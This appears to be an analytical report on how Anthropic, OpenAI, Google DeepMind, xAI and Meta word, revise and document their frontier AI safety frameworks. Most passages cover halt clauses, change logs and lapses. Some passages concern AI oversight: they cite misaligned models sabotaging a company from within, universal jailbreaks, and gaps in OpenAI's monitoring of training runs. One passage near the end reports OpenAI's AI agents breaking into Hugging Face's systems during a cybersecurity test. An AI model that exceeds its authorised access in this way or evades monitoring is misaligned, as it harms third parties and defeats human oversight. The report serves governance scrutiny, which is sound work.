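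The other half of the condition leaves much less of a record. The policy doesn't define "soon" or "significant lead", and the appendix containing this promise doesn't name anyone to judge them, although the Responsible Scaling Officer has a general duty to interpret the policy. Anthropic must include an analysis of competitors in a Risk Report only if it uses marginal risk to justify going ahead. No clause specifically requires the company to record a decision that a rival is about to catch up.

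An outsider who saw development continue could not tell whether Anthropic had judged its lead too small, had found its safety argument strong enough, or had never looked into the question. A different guess about a rival's schedule might have reversed the decision, but nobody outside would know which rival or how many months were involved. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether the condition applies. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it could do so and still decide against a pause.

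OpenAI's commitment to halt is firmer. The company must "halt further development" of a Critical model, whatever its competitors are doing, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet its standard for such models. But OpenAI writes that standard, and the framework doesn't require it to publish the standard or get outside agreement that it is adequate. If OpenAI published a dated standard, outsiders could check whether it existed before development resumed.

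### Safeguards that follow a competitor down

A marginal-risk clause lets a company consider its competitors' behaviour when it judges its own risk. Under OpenAI's clause, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and provide information to support that claim.

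If a rival's safeguards stopped 60 of every 100 dangerous requests and OpenAI's stopped 95, OpenAI could lower its own to 70 and still be more protective than the rival, but it would let through 30 requests instead of 5. Whether this is acceptable depends on who sends them. The extra 25 might add little if they come from determined attackers, who would already have gone to the weaker model. But the change would make a real difference to what someone who only uses ChatGPT could do. The clause relies on the word "meaningfully" to separate these cases.

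Still, outsiders would know that OpenAI had used this clause, because it has promised to acknowledge doing so. They would also know who made the judgment, since the Safety Advisory Group advises and leadership decides. They could use the information OpenAI must share to test its comparison with the rival, but not necessarily its claim that overall risk hadn't risen.

Competitors can also affect the decision without any acknowledgement from OpenAI. In its ordinary assessment of whether safeguards are sufficient, the Safety Advisory Group has to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the safeguards on them. The framework doesn't explain how this fits with the special clause. The group could conclude that weaker safeguards are sufficient because similar models are already available, and OpenAI could treat this as an ordinary judgement rather than an adjustment it has to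 announce.

Anthropic's marginal-risk clause applies when the risk from AI across the industry is high and Anthropic justifies its decision to go ahead "partly" by the risk that other companies' systems pose anyway. The Risk Report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the assessment. It must also cover the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a "major role", the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

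The first duty would give readers a good account of the decision if the redactions left enough of it. The second depends on the difference between "partly" and "major", and the policy doesn't assign that judgement to anyone. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer probably make it first, even though the extra approval is meant to limit their authority. If they consider the argument's role minor, the board and the Trust could still object, but they receive the report only after the decision is approved. Anthropic could close this gap by requiring board and Trust approval whenever the argument plays any part.

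### A threshold that rests on "meaningful"

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry depends on whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help. The framework doesn't define the word, but OpenAI makes it more definite before testing by setting "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests. If a model scores below these thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it is not High. The group can also ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory experiment, and it weighs all the evidence, not only the test scores.

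Under these rules, the hypothetical company described earlier, which released a model that scored 57 percent against a threshold of 60, would have had to set that threshold beforehand and document the group's reasoning. Its staff could then check the judgement, but outsiders could do so only if the company published both the threshold and the score. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its capability evaluations and its reasoning for major deployments, but doesn't specifically promise to publish the threshold.

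Outsiders would learn that a model had reached the threshold if OpenAI said so, but they couldn't easily spot a model that OpenAI had wrongly placed below it. The group makes the judgement, and its chair has the final word within the group. A few more correct answers or a laboratory result might decide a close call, and a reader would need to see both the threshold and the evidence to know what decided it.

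According to its legal document, OpenAI has sometimes taken a more cautious approach to close calls, treating models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. Under that approach, the invented model would count as having reached the threshold, because the threshold fell within its margin of error. OpenAI gives this as an example of past practice and doesn't commit to doing it every time. If it did, an outsider who knew the score, the number of questions and the threshold could predict the finding and notice an exception.

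### A halt clause rewritten

Anthropic could make its promise to delay checkable without defining a significant lead in advance. It could keep the present wording and add something like this:

> Within 14 days of concluding that a model is highly capable, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will sign a dated finding on whether Anthropic has a significant lead. They will estimate how many months the nearest competitor is behind, give their evidence, record any dissent, and state what evidence would change their minds. The board and the Trust will receive the finding within a week. Anthropic will publish the conclusion and the estimate within 90 days and mark anything it withholds. It will follow the same steps before it ends a delay because it has lost its lead.

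The two executives could still decide whether a four-month lead is significant. But if they called four months significant once and insignificant the next time, they would have to explain the difference. Competitors' later releases would also show whether the executives' estimates had been accurate.

If Anthropic published a finding that it was ahead, some competitors might hurry or take more risks to catch up. Thieves would also learn whose model is worth stealing, and the finding might reveal a model that Anthropic hadn't yet announced. Waiting 90 days reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. If publication would still be dangerous after that, Anthropic could extend the delay, as long as the board and the Trust had the full finding and the public knew that the company was withholding one. Anthropic would also have to accept that some of its forecasts would turn out badly wrong in public.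 It could no longer let a delay lapse without outsiders noticing, which is the reason for rewriting the clause.

A more serious objection is that the 14 days start only when Anthropic concludes that a model is highly capable, so executives who dislike the new duty have a reason not to reach that conclusion. The current policy has the same weakness. It requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and redacts important information, and Anthropic decides whether the model is highly capable. If Anthropic decides it is not, the company avoids both the promise to delay and the required review, although the Trust can still ask for a review. It would therefore be better for an outside reviewer to check findings just below the threshold too.

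### How much vagueness the arguments for discretion justify

Anthropic's main argument for its conditional promises is that one company can't make the industry safe by itself. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. If this is right, it is a reason to make a promise depend on what competitors do. The condition can still be specific, since a company can promise to delay while it is at least six months ahead as easily as while it has a "significant lead".

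A better reason for vague wording is that the science of measurement is immature. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold buffer between current models and the danger threshold. The company dropped this figure in 2024, partly because it didn't think the science could support that much precision. It has revised its definition of automated research twice since February 2026, and admits that the definition has been hard to apply. A company that had to set every number years ahead would probably set some of them badly, and then have to either follow a bad rule or break its promise.

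As with Microsoft's qualitative thresholds, this argument is much weaker once the company has tested a model. If the company is still unsure whether it set the threshold in the right place, it can publish that uncertainty along with the threshold.

Unforeseen cases justify a general power to depart from a rule. A new kind of attack might make the planned safeguards useless, or a test might turn out to measure the wrong thing. Discretion can also allow more caution, as when OpenAI treated models as dangerous without proof that they were. But a company with this power can still report each use of it. Anthropic already makes a similar promise about the safeguards described in its Risk Reports, committing either to keep its practice in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy changes.

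Security and trade secrets are good reasons to redact or delay a record, as the Seoul commitments allow, but they rarely require a company to hide the date of a decision or who made it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to explain it briefly, so readers of a Risk Report know where something is missing. Security and trade secrets don't explain why a company would leave a word in the rule itself undefined, unless the definition would help an attacker. A definition that shows exactly which laboratory skills a model still lacks might do so, in which case the company could give it to its board and outside reviewers and publish only a summary.

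Rules can also encourage compliance on paper. Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment every three months, but found that this led its teams to run tests often instead of improving them. It changed the rule to require an assessment after six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold increase in effective computing power. Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to review whether it followed its main procedures. The company could pass this review despite a poor decision, because the review doesn't cover the quality of its decisions.

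This is a reason to have fewer fixed schedules and prescribed tests, and to let the experts choose their methods. A written explanation of a decision is harder to fake than a completed schedule, but participants who expect their doubts to be published may stop expressing them or write only what the lawyers approve. That justifies keeping the full minutes confidential to the board and outside reviewers, while publishing the decision, the main grounds for it and the names of those responsible.

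## What changes between versions, and what change logs show

A company can replace a precise halt clause a few months after writing it. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. To find out whether its promises became stronger or weaker, an outsider has to compare the versions and check the result against Anthropic's own change log.

### How to compare two versions

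Comparing two versions of a framework starts with dated copies of both files. Version numbers aren't enough, because Meta once put a different text online under the same number.

The reader then pairs the clauses that serve the same purpose and labels each pair stricter, looser, clearer or moved. A clause that seems to be missing may have moved elsewhere, such as to a footnote or an appendix. Raising a threshold can loosen a rule. If the invented company with the 200-question exam raised its threshold from 60 to 65 percent, fewer models would trigger the stricter safeguards.

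Finally, the reader looks for each change in the change log and notes whether the company gives a reason. A company can list a change without explaining it, or explain a decision at length without listing the clauses it affected.

The company's own labels for changes can be misleading. In its log for version 2.0, under a heading that begins with "Clarified", Anthropic reported that it had dropped a commitment to protect models at its basic security level against distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. This loosened the requirements, although Anthropic did list the change and explain that these models had not yet reached a harmful level of capability.

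### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic organised its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline. Anthropic required the stricter ASL-3 safeguards once, for example, a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It left the higher levels largely undefined.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reprints the log entries for every earlier version. The table takes one change from each revision.

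| Version | Date | One of the changes | Direction | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and operate on its own no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically, only more testing and faster preparation | Looser | Yes, with a reason |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | Looser | Yes, with a reason |
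| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers fewer kinds of insider | Looser | In part, with reasons |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Looser | No, but the entry links to a post with reasons |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | "Doubling the rate of progress" refers to AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity | Clearer | Yes, with a reason |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers | Stricter | Yes, without a reason |
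| 3.3 | May 2026 | A new definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed | Yes, with a brief reason |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report | Stricter | Yes, without a reason |

Most revisions moved the policy in more than one direction. For example, version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that significantly advance AI development, and version 3.0 introduced the Risk Reports.

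The direction of a change can also depend on which versions a reader compares. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), regular staff received summaries of the company's reports on its models, and a smaller group received a fuller text. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) promised complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. In version 3.4, Anthropic cut this to at least 200 employees and promised the rest a minimally redacted copy, explaining that the company was growing and that some information was too sensitive to share so widely. Version 3.4 therefore gives staff less access than version 3.1 but more than version 2.2.

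Version 3.3 made one part of the weapons threshold stricter and another probably looser. The old threshold required a model to give significant help towards weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The new one covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, so less severe weapons now count. But the model must also be able to replace scarce experts, of whom Anthropic suggests there are only hundreds, across the whole process from design to release, which is harder to reach than "significantly help". The only explanation in the log entry is that the revised threshold better tracks "the threat model of concern", so a reader couldn't tell from it that the threshold had moved in both directions.

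Anthropic also keeps a web page of policy updates, which doesn't always match the change log in the policy itself. On the page, Anthropic describes version 2.1 as minor updates and mentions a new, general commitment to reconsider the thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. It doesn't mention there that this replaced a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time a model reached the current one. Anthropic does disclose the removal in the log, and explains that dangerous capabilities don't naturally come grouped in levels.

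### The May 2025 change to security against insiders

The ASL-3 security standard lists the attackers from whom Anthropic must be able to protect its model weights. The list includes "internal employees" in both Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and version 2.2. The versions differ in a footnote to those words, so a reader who compared only the main text would have missed the change.

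| Subject | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat that Anthropic promises to counter | "Most insider risk" | "Basic insider risk" | Not mentioned |
| Insiders it leaves out | "Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "Sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" | Listed, with reasons |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Not defined | An insider who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights | Not mentioned |
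| Future improvements | Part of preparing for ASL-4 | Part of preparing for "higher security levels" | Not mentioned |

The definition in the third row matters most. Anthropic defines a "sophisticated insider" by access, not skill, although the term suggests a trained spy. It therefore includes an engineer who can request temporary access to the weights and decides to sell them. The standard in version 2.1 covered this engineer unless he was highly skilled and working for a foreign state, but the standard in version 2.2 doesn't cover him at all. A reader of the log would learn that Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders, but not that the term includes this engineer.

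Anthropic gave separate reasons for the two dangers that called for ASL-3 security. For weapons, it argued that the main danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak that works on almost any question than through theft, and that only a few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. For automated AI research, it argued that the danger comes mostly from an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal the system.

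The argument about weapons has a weak point, because one thief could put the weights online and give everyone a copy without safeguards. The small number of capable employees makes theft less likely, but it doesn't limit how many people could use the stolen model. The argument about automated research is stronger, as long as Anthropic is right about where the danger comes from.

Despite its gaps, this entry is more useful than most. Anthropic identified the main change to the clause, gave reasons that outsiders can dispute, and published a marked-up text that shows what the entry left out.

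### The removal of the pause pledge

In 2023, Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks at an acceptable level. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0. The new text in the table comes from version 3.1, issued five weeks later. That version's change log lists only one change to the rules on pausing, a statement that Anthropic may also consider a pause in cases the policy doesn't cover.

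| Subject | Version 2.2 | New text | Log entry for 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model without the required security | Anthropic "will pause training" until ASL-3 security is in place and sufficient | Anthropic must delay only in two situations, both defined by what competitors do | Not mentioned |
| Existing model without the required safeguards | Equivalent interim measures or, if those fail, withdrawal of the model or deletion of its weights | No such rule; Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones | Not mentioned |
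| Competitors with weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its required safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | If this partly justifies going ahead, Anthropic must compare itself with competitors in a Risk Report | Not mentioned |
| Board and Trust | Receive the decision before the company acts on it | Receive the decision promptly after executives approve the Risk Report | Not mentioned |

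As the third row shows, the old pledge let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to. Pausing was still the default, unless a competitor's behaviour gave Anthropic grounds to relax its requirements. Since the revision, the default is to continue, and Anthropic has to pause only if its competitors' behaviour makes the disadvantages of a delay small enough.

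In one of the two situations, Anthropic has a significant lead over everyone else. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic must then match or exceed the competitors' overall protection, and delay until it can. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt with no greater burden, Anthropic promises only to make a significant effort to match it, not necessarily to delay.

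Neither duty to delay applies in a race between several companies if Anthropic has no lead and at least one competitor is careless. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or openly lower its safeguards in that situation.

In the two-sentence log entry for version 3.0, Anthropic calls the update a comprehensive rewrite and links to a post for a summary and its reasons. It had promised in version 2.2 to record "any differences" in a change log, but this entry doesn't name any clauses. The update page offers marked-up texts for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, though not for 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read, but Anthropic could have published a table listing each old commitment and what happened to it.

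Such a table would have included some removals that drew less attention than the pause. The policy's thresholds no longer cover radiological and nuclear weapons, only chemical and biological ones. Version 3.1 also lacks version 2.2's commitment to keep assessing models that could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. Anthropic may have moved some of this to its Frontier Compliance Framework, but neither the log nor the post shows where to find it.

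### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

In the linked post, Anthropic (2026) describes three difficulties with the old policy. The first is that models approached thresholds without clearly passing them. In biology, its models did well enough on most quick tests that the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but its uncertainty made it hard to convince other companies and governments to act.

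The second difficulty is political. Anthropic had hoped governments would step in as the dangers became clearer, but found that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. The third is that one company may be unable to meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report according to which security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

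Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could comply easily, but decided this would go against the spirit of the policy. It preferred to admit the problem and change the policy before its models reached those levels.

The post doesn't mention pausing. In it, Anthropic describes "more realistic unilateral commitments" without saying which commitments it gave up. Anthropic is more direct in the policy's introduction, where it explains that it used to promise acceptable risk levels regardless of what other developers did, and that it can no longer commit to this alone.

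Critics, including Zvi Mowshowitz and the Future of Life Institute's panel, thought the loss outweighed these reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the SaferAI study, describes how rules that depend on competitors can weaken everyone's standards, because a company that lowers its safeguards also lowers the baseline for the others. The study also includes a reply from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company when others go ahead with fewer safeguards.

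The three difficulties don't support the change equally. Ambiguous thresholds are a weak reason to drop the pause, because Anthropic could improve the tests or treat doubtful cases as dangerous, as it did. Unattainable safeguards are a better reason, but the pledge was meant for exactly that case, in which the company can build a model but can't make it safe. If Anthropic expects that to happen, keeping the pledge would probably have meant stopping. Whether it was right to drop the pledge therefore depends mainly on whether a careful company's pause would leave frontier development to careless ones.

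Anthropic's own account of what worked also counts against the change. The company says it built better filters against dangerous requests because the old policy required them before it could launch a model. It hopes public goals will create similar pressure, but missing a goal wouldn't stop a launch.

### A definition that affects other promises

Later in 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold for automated AI research, and with it the promise to delay. Version 2.2 had tied this threshold to the rate of progress between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated that over this period the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms multiplied its effect by 2.8 a year, and that improvements after training multiplied it by another 3. The combined gain was about 35-fold a year (4.2 × 2.8 × 3). A model would cross the threshold if it helped fit two years of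 such progress into one, a gain of about 1,200-fold (35 × 35), which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

By version 3.1, Anthropic was comparing progress with the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to the research. In version 3.4, progress must also reach twice the fastest rate that developers sustained before AI contributed much.

Suppose the fastest sustained progress in the past was a ninefold gain a year. Chips then become scarce, and without help from AI the gain would fall to threefold a year, but AI systems do enough of the research to keep it at ninefold. This is twice the rate expected without them, since a ninefold gain would take two years at the threefold rate (3 × 3). Anthropic could have counted this as crossing the threshold under version 3.1, but it can't under version 3.4, because progress is no faster than it used to be.

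Anthropic discusses this kind of case in the log, arguing that if other factors keep slowing progress while AI speeds it up, the trend may continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. This reason is clear, and outsiders can dispute it. But the promise to delay and the required outside review both depend on the same threshold, so Anthropic also postponed both by making it harder to reach. The log entry mentions neither effect. To find such effects, readers have to search the rest of the policy for every use of the revised term.

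### How other companies record their changes

Anthropic's change log is incomplete, but several other companies give outsiders even less information about changes. SaferAI could compare two versions each from Google DeepMind and xAI because both companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that some commitments became weaker without a clear justification.

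Google DeepMind used to list what it would monitor after releasing a model, including attempted misuse and the results of continued testing. Version 3.0 of its framework refers only to "post-market monitoring". The company had also promised to update its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model's risk is acceptable, through further testing and revised threat models. Now it says it "may" update them if monitoring makes this necessary. It replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and merged two cyber thresholds, which had included numbers, into one definition. The researchers also found a new provision that lets the company consider competitors' risk when it decides on a release.

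xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outside testers examine its safeguards. Under the August version, xAI "may" give approved testers or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications, which is a different and much more limited measure. The draft also committed xAI to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, and the August version changed this to "may" as well.

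The most troubling case is xAI's. SaferAI reports that xAI's final framework dropped thresholds that were in the draft, and that xAI's Grok 4 model exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests. xAI may have had a good reason, such as discovering that a test was a poor measure of real danger. But unless it explains the change, outsiders can't tell whether it corrected a bad threshold or removed one because its model had crossed it.

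SaferAI argues that change logs should include reasons, because the wording alone rarely shows why a text became weaker. The company may have learned something, simplified its public document while keeping its internal rules, or lowered its standards. SaferAI cites version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as evidence that a company can explain a major change publicly. Anthropic gave extensive reasons, but it didn't provide a list of changes that would let readers check whether those reasons covered everything.

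OpenAI introduced the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework with a post on its website. Comparing the new version with the 2023 text shows that it omits the team for identifying new kinds of risk that the earlier text promised. OpenAI's promise to publish its reasons for material changes, as California law requires, covers only its Frontier Governance Framework. Meta left the least record of its changes, since outsiders know that it replaced its file only because someone had kept the earlier one.

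### The archive of Roadmap goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a published set of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals include keeping central records of all critical AI development work and developing a way to find jailbreaks that outperforms the hundreds of people in the company's bug bounty programme. Anthropic calls the goals nonbinding but promises to grade its progress publicly and to keep past Roadmaps on the same page as the current one.

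In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals. It had finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards, and it had launched a set of ambitious security research projects. It replaced the second goal with more detailed goals for those projects.

A change log records changes to a company's promises, while this archive also records whether the company did what it set out to do. If Anthropic replaces a goal with an easier one, readers can compare the two. Anthropic has promised to try not to lower a goal simply because it can't achieve it, and each Risk Report must cover changes to the Roadmap and any missed goals.

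The archive's usefulness as evidence still depends on Anthropic's own grading and on how easy each goal is to check. A company can launch a research project without making progress on the problem, so the April result is weak evidence of better security. The goal of beating the bug bounty participants is harder to meet, and meeting it would be stronger evidence, but only if Anthropic publishes how it made the comparison. The public version of the Roadmap is also redacted, so some goals may change without outsiders knowing.

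### What even a complete log would miss

A company can change what it does without changing its framework. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it expected roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on ASL-3 security. It could have cut that share from 10 percent to 5, and the text would still have been accurate. The same policy mentions a confidential list of weapons-related capabilities that would lead Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic could have loosened its threshold in practice by shortening that list, without producing a new version or a log entry. It planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes, which might have noticed the change, but the public could not have.

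A framework's text can also become stricter while the company's practice stays the same. When version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework added a requirement to disclose redactions, the company noted that its previous Risk Report already met this standard.

Other changes are too small for a company to list, and only a marked-up text reliably shows them. In its 2026 entries, Anthropic mentions minor edits for style, clarity and terminology without itemising them. Most are probably harmless, but one word can change the meaning, as with the difference between "most" and "basic" insider risk and xAI's change from "would" to "may". Between versions 3.1 and 3.4, Anthropic's condition for automated research went from a trend that "could lead" to greater acceleration to one that "seems likely to lead" to it, which requires stronger evidence. Anthropic explains the revision to that threshold in the log for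 version 3.4 but doesn't mention this phrase. It also used to promise to publish a new text before any change took effect, and now it may publish the text on the same day.

A change log gives the date a change took effect, but not when the company began to consider it or which models it was testing at the time. Anthropic narrowed its insider clause on 14 May 2025, when all its models were still at ASL-2, and put ASL-3 safeguards into use later that month, so it loosened the standard shortly before it first had to meet it. Perhaps the security team discovered while preparing that one requirement added little protection, or the company couldn't meet the requirement in time. Anthropic could have written the same log entry in either case.

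A company could settle part of this by stating in the change log whether the old wording would have required anything different for a model it was already testing. If that would reveal an unreleased product, it could add the statement when it releases the model.

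## What companies report about their own decisions and lapses

A change log records a company's rules, but not how the company applied them to a particular model or whether it broke them. Outsiders depend largely on the company's own reports for that information. Since every company wants to look careful, an admission that makes it look worse is stronger evidence than a favourable account.

### What a Risk Report adds to a system card

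Anthropic publishes a system card when it launches a model, and a Risk Report every three to six months regardless of launches. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic says that the two share much of their content but that it aims to make the Risk Reports more thorough. Both present test results and safeguards. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must also explain how those results led to its decision, by assessing the remaining risk, for each threat and overall, and weighing it against the benefits. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

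Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, and in some cases outsiders must review it too. Each report covers every model that Anthropic has released to the public by a "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic published a report on 1 July with a coverage date of 1 June, and the next one on 1 January, a model released on 2 June might not appear in a Risk Report for seven months, though its system card would provide most of the missing information in the meantime.

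A model that Anthropic uses only internally may have no system card because it is not launched. Anthropic includes such a model in a Risk Report only if it determines that the model's risks, from misaligned behaviour or from automating research, significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research always qualify. Once Anthropic decides that an internal model is significantly riskier than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, but it has no deadline for making that decision.

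Shortly before the first Risk Report, Anthropic showed how useful such reports can be by publishing a narrower one on the potential for sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Its policy at the time required a written case about the risks of misaligned models once a model crossed a threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published the report anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

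The hypothetical company with the 200-question exam was in a similar position and published one sentence. Anthropic published an argument that outsiders could examine, although its policy didn't require one for a finding of "below".

### The lapses of Anthropic's first year

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first version of its policy and reported four lapses.

| What the policy called for | What Anthropic did | What it changed |
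|---|---|---|
| A round of tests every three months | Finished the latest round three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
| Specified placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | Used other tasks without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether it had to | Removed the ambiguity |
| Tests that draw out what the model can do | Left basic techniques out of some tests | Began to track such gaps |
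| Tests that can establish a sixfold buffer below the danger threshold | In one domain, relied on observation and rough predictions | Replaced the buffer with informal estimates |

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That is easy to believe of the first, since the testers used the three days to improve their work. The third could matter more, because one of the missing techniques was best-of-N, in which testers let a model try a task several times and keep the best attempt. If a model succeeds 20 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, it has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Someone trying to misuse the model could also make repeated attempts at any task where success is easy to recognise. Anthropic thought the techniques might have improved performance only slightly, and it may have been right, but it didn't give scores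 with and without them.

Anthropic also gave two accounts of the review that don't quite match. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) mentions the first three lapses and says the company's methods still showed that its models were sufficiently far from the thresholds. The fourth lapse appears only on the page of policy updates, where Anthropic concedes that its techniques couldn't confidently predict the buffer. Both statements could be true if the models were far below the thresholds, but someone who read only the announcement would have missed the lapse most relevant to how far below they were.

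In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded by changing the rule. It concluded from the review that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better. A rule that makes testers rush is a bad rule, and changing it openly is better than ignoring it. But a company that simply disliked being bound by its rules would also want to change them, so the reasons for a change matter as much as the admission of a lapse.

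The later entries on the update page, up to May 2026, list no further lapses. Since version 3.0, Anthropic is supposed to report lapses mainly in its Risk Reports, which must describe "noteworthy" cases in which its safeguards changed or departed from the previous report, even temporarily. This requirement covers some departures that break no rule, but Anthropic might not consider a three-day delay noteworthy.

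### What employees can report

Employees may know of breaches that a company's own review misses, because reviewers find only what they look for. Anthropic has a procedure for employees to report these breaches. It released an updated version internally in February 2026 and published it in March. According to Anthropic, the update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might violate the policy. Asking informally is useful because it can be unclear whether a rule applies, as with the placeholder tasks in 2024.

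Anthropic employees can report anonymously or under their own names. The company must investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the employee from retaliation. It has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. An employee whose contract includes a non-disparagement clause may disclose that the clause exists.

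Anthropic's board receives a quarterly update on the reports, including those the company couldn't substantiate. The public has no right to a similar update. Anthropic could publish how many reports it received each year and how many it confirmed, which would reveal little about who had complained. A total of zero could mean either that there were no breaches or that employees didn't trust the procedure.

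### OpenAI's monitoring gap

OpenAI's closest equivalent followed an accident in July 2026, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The following month, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had focused on models in internal use and on its frontier training runs, and had not covered all the training and other work in which models used tools.

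OpenAI presents this as a weakness it has since fixed. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, it now monitors reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests with tools. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. It expects staff to pause the work if the monitors raise a highest-priority alert and staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is false.

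OpenAI doesn't say whether the gap violated its own framework. For models at the High level in cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour in "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI had treated some of its models as High since February, so whether it complied may depend on whether a large test counts as internal deployment. OpenAI explained what went wrong in more technical detail than Anthropic did, but Anthropic compared its conduct with its policy rule by rule.

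OpenAI has also admitted smaller mistakes. According to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the tests. Six days after launch, it expanded the card's description of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

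OpenAI's classification of Astra as Critical in cybersecurity is its best-documented recent decision of this kind. Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a general goal. Hardened systems have extra protection against attack.

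The table shows what OpenAI's published account contains at each step, with the later decision on Astra's successor for comparison.

| Step | Evidence | Decider | Reasons | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August: OpenAI cannot rule out Critical | Mentions tests and expert assessments, but gives no results | Not named | Strong preliminary performance | None shown |
| August: OpenAI pauses some work | Describes the kinds of work, without a full list | Not named | The work doesn't meet new security requirements | None shown |
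| 1 September: OpenAI rates Astra Critical | Test results and accounts of expert assessments | Not named | Astra exploited hardened software | None shown |
| 3 September: OpenAI releases Astra | System card, with a summary of an internal report on safeguards | OpenAI leadership, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | The safeguards are sufficient | None shown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | None | Not named | OpenAI needs more time to meet its standards | None shown |

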